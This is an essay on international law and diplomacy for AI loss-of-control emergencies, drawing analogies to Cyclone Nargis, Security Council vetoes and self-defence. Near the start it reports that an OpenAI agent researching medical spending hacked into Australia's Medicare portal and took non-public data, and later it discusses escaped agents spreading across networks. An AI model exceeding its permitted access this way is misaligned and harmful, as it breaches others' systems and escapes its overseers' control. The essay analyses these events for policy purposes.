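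Russia could also object on a principle it has already stated. In October 2026 its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Council that scientific advances threaten international peace only in the wrong hands, according to Подмосковье сегодня's *Небензя*. He was arguing against new restrictions on military AI. The principle fits a loss of control badly, because nobody would then control the system.

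### When AI agents reached other countries in 2026

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model broke into a website of Australia's national health insurance system, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based largely on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The model, working as an agent, was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

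OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and nine days went by before the prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials knew.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for how the company had handled the breaches. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he called them accidental and supported mandatory reporting. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the Medicare breach might never have become known without the company's email. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal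 and state government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

Australia set up a task force, reviewed its own systems and considered whether the breach had broken Australian law. Ministers also planned AI safety legislation for 2027. Australia responded as a government would to a foreign company that had broken into its computers. The published accounts contain no Australian claim to a right to act inside the United States, and the accounts of that autumn's diplomacy contain no such claim by any other government. This is weak evidence of what states would do in a catastrophe, because nobody died in Australia, the company was cooperating with Australian authorities, and Australia is a close American ally.

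The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, with France in the chair. Bengio had told it a year earlier that the loss of human control was among the AI risks relevant to its work, according to the United Nations. This time the heads of three AI companies spoke too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that misuse and loss of control were grave enough for the Council to consider, as dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports. He suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted governments to be able to verify each other's commitments and notify each other of serious incidents, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*.

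Governments agreed on much less. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted countries to build their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing best practices. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. China's tone had changed since 2008, when it denied that the cyclone was the Council's business. Its position may not have changed much, because a state can support cross-border cooperation and still insist that its own consent is required.

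Two days after the Council meeting, the White House announced a channel for the United States and China to tell each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Its stated purpose is prompt warning, and neither published text would let either country send engineers to the other.

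Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, again on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the Chinese account, in which Xi urged coordination to keep AI under human control at all times. Neither account covers what the two governments would do if AI did not remain under human control. Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation of AI the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

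### A body to do what ASEAN did

Indonesia said in 2008 that there were better forums than the Council, and ASEAN's later success partly supported this view. Russia made a similar objection at the September meeting. РАПСИ's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports that its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, argued that Western states were over-represented on the Council and might use it to impose a self-serving approach on everyone else. He wanted specialised bodies to deal with AI instead. Russia had already warned against Western-led rules at a Council debate in December 2024, covered in the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*.

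Repkin would send the question of AI-assisted cyberattacks to the UN's Global Mechanism on digital security, and military AI to an expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva. That group had just adopted a consensus report with a working definition of such weapons. The group's work is useful, but it took years, which is too slow for runaway agents that might do their damage in a day.

ASEAN could help in 2008 because the junta trusted it and its members could organise relief. No existing body has both advantages in an AI emergency. The General Assembly has created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to Life.ru's *Правила для ИИ и безопасность в сети* (2026). The panel might be able to judge whether a claim of lost control was credible, but it has no engineers to send. The Global Mechanism could pass on warnings, since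 its predecessor set up a directory of officials to contact about cyber incidents.

The US–China channel comes closest, because it connects the two governments with authority over most of the leading developers, but Australia could not have used it in June. If an American system escaped, Washington might be least willing to admit the Chinese specialists best qualified to help. The neighbours Myanmar trusted could deliver rice as well as anyone, but the countries with the skills to help in an AI emergency are mostly rivals.

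The International Atomic Energy Agency is a better model. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments quickly concluded treaties on early notice of nuclear accidents and on assistance, which the agency helps to arrange at a state's request. A similar body for AI would still need the affected state's consent, as ASEAN did, but it could settle in advance whom to call and how visiting engineers would protect secrets.

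Repkin has a point about who sits on the Council, but a more inclusive body would not necessarily reach agreement. In November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Western governments objected particularly to its provisions on sharing technology. The American position is harder to accommodate than Indonesia's was, because Indonesia preferred another forum to the Council, while the Trump administration opposes giving any global body authority over AI.

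### Pretexts and pressure when the facts are hard to check

By mid-May 2008 nobody outside the junta seriously doubted that most survivors in the delta had received no aid, but the evidence for a loss of control of an AI would be mostly in a company's internal records. Information Age reports that in October OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for incidents like the Australian one, using around 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If a company has to work that hard to find out what its own agents did, a foreign government has little chance of checking independently.

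Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, see the main weakness of the US–China channel as the leading companies' failure to give either government the information it would carry. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China regulates AI more, but divides responsibility among several agencies and has no specialised body for AI safety.

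A false accusation would therefore be easy to make and hard to refute. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the Council with intelligence that Iraq was hiding weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. A claim that a rival has lost control of a secret AI system would be at least as difficult to test. Inspecting the laboratory is the obvious test, but it would also show the accuser its rival's technology. Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. Fu said that the American approach would help "some major powers", as CNews renders it, to keep a monopoly. Each country would probably see the other's demand for inspection as an attempt to gain ground.

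The fear of a pretext is thus more reasonable in an AI emergency than it was after Nargis. But that fear may also lead governments to dismiss a true alarm as false.

The argument that pressure would be counterproductive also gets stronger. The junta could keep relief workers out, but it had no special knowledge that the survivors needed. A government whose laboratory has lost control of a system may have the only people who understand that system, and can tell them to say nothing. Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. A government that expected sanctions or a foreign inspection would have more reason to wait. A powerful government could also retaliate, which Myanmar could hardly do.

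Delay, though, would be worse than in 2008. It took nearly three weeks of diplomacy after Kouchner's statement to open the delta, and runaway agents could spread widely in that time. This is a good reason to arrange warnings and assistance before an emergency, when nobody has to admit that something has gone wrong to take part.

Unlike France in 2008, other governments could also disconnect hospitals and power stations from the affected networks, or order companies on their own territory to stop hosting the agents, without anyone else's consent. Disconnection would be disruptive and would not help people in the country where the agents were doing most harm, but it would reduce the need to coerce anyone.

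### The veto

China had investments and an ally to protect in Myanmar, but in an AI emergency a permanent member of the Security Council might be protecting itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are under the Chinese government's authority. If one of these developers' systems escaped and the Council considered ordering the developer's government to shut down data centres or admit inspectors, that government could veto the resolution.

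The UN Charter has a partial safeguard that does not cover this case. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on coercive measures under Chapter VII. Members have seldom abstained even when the rule required it.

A permanent member cannot use its veto to stop the Security Council from discussing an emergency, because decisions about the agenda are procedural and need only nine votes. Since 2022 the General Assembly has also met to debate each veto. It can call an emergency session and recommend measures to its members, including collective ones, but it cannot order the United States or China to do anything.

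In practice the Council could coerce only states that have neither a veto nor a protector with one. Suppose an American company's agents were running on computers in a small country that refused to switch them off. The Council might act against that country but not against the United States. This could be justified if the computers were there, but it would confirm poorer states' suspicion that coercive rules are meant for them. It would also achieve little if the developer and other copies of the system were in California.

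One more hopeful difference from 2008 is that a permanent member whose laboratory lost control of an AI system would probably be among the victims, whereas China lost nothing when aid failed to reach the delta. That member would want the system stopped and might accept a resolution that offered help, as the countries affected by Ebola did. The veto matters most when the government would be shielding its own conduct, as in case B, in which ministers hide the disaster, and case C, in which a government uses AI against its own people.

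### The right to life and the duty to regulate

Since the Council could not be relied on, the duties that states owe people without it matter. Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is. Their argument depends on the precautionary principle, which is best known from environmental law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying preventive measures when an activity might cause serious and irreversible harm.

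They reason that few experts would put the probability of extinction at zero, and that nobody could reverse it. They consider precaution a general principle of international law, which therefore applies to AI even though no AI treaty mentions extinction. They argue that precaution and the right to life together oblige states to regulate AI development before the danger is certain.

It would follow that a government cannot excuse itself by saying that its companies have lost control of a system, and must still do whatever it can, such as ordering data centres to shut down. Druzin and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires a way to deactivate high-risk systems safely, but they call the practical effectiveness of such measures debatable.

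The claim about the precautionary principle is the weakest step in the argument. Druzin and colleagues accept that the principle's legal limits are still disputed, and governments disagree about whether it is binding law. The principle also gives little guidance on how much regulation is enough. The United States could say that voluntary commitments and its own testing satisfy the duty, and no international court has general jurisdiction to rule otherwise.

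Even if the argument succeeds completely, it creates a duty to regulate but no right for other states to use force against those that fail to do so. Precaution might even count against intervention, because bombing a nuclear power's data centres on uncertain evidence would itself risk an irreversible catastrophe.

### Refusing help and refusing to shut down

The proposed ban on arbitrarily refusing aid would probably apply to the ministers in case B, who turn away doctors and generators. A government would have better reasons for refusing foreign engineers who wanted access to its most advanced AI systems. Anyone applying the rule fairly would consider whether the government had offered conditions that protected its secrets, such as supervising the engineers or inviting them from a neutral country.

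The rule does not directly apply to a country that hosts the agents' computers but is not suffering itself, since it concerns help for a state's own population. By analogy, that country should need a good reason to refuse a request to shut the computers down, but existing law gives the victims a firmer claim. The International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The host could plead ignorance, but a prompt warning with evidence would make that much harder. Even so, an unlawful refusal to shut the computers down, like a refusal of aid, would not permit anyone to enter the country by force.

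### Self-defence

Self-defence is the only generally accepted basis for using force without either consent or a Council vote. France could not have claimed it in 2008 because Myanmar had not attacked anyone. A state that wanted to destroy a foreign data centre in self-defence would have to meet several conditions.

- **An armed attack.** Many governments accept that a cyber operation can qualify if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. The Medicare breach was nowhere near that level. Agents that killed thousands of people might reach it, though lawyers would dispute whether there can be an armed attack that no human intended.
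- **A link to the state where the force is used.** The traditional rule requires that state to have sent the attackers or been substantially involved. The United States and some others also claim a right to strike where the host is "unwilling or unable" to stop an attack, which many governments reject.
- **Necessity.** Force must be a last resort. It would not be necessary if the operator would switch the computers off on request, and it could achieve little if copies of the agents were running elsewhere.
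- **Proportionality.** The attacker may not do more than it needs to stop the attack, and must take account of the hospitals and other services that depend on the same data centre.

The state must also report its action to the Council immediately. If the data centre was in a permanent member's territory, that member could veto any resolution condemning its response to the strike.
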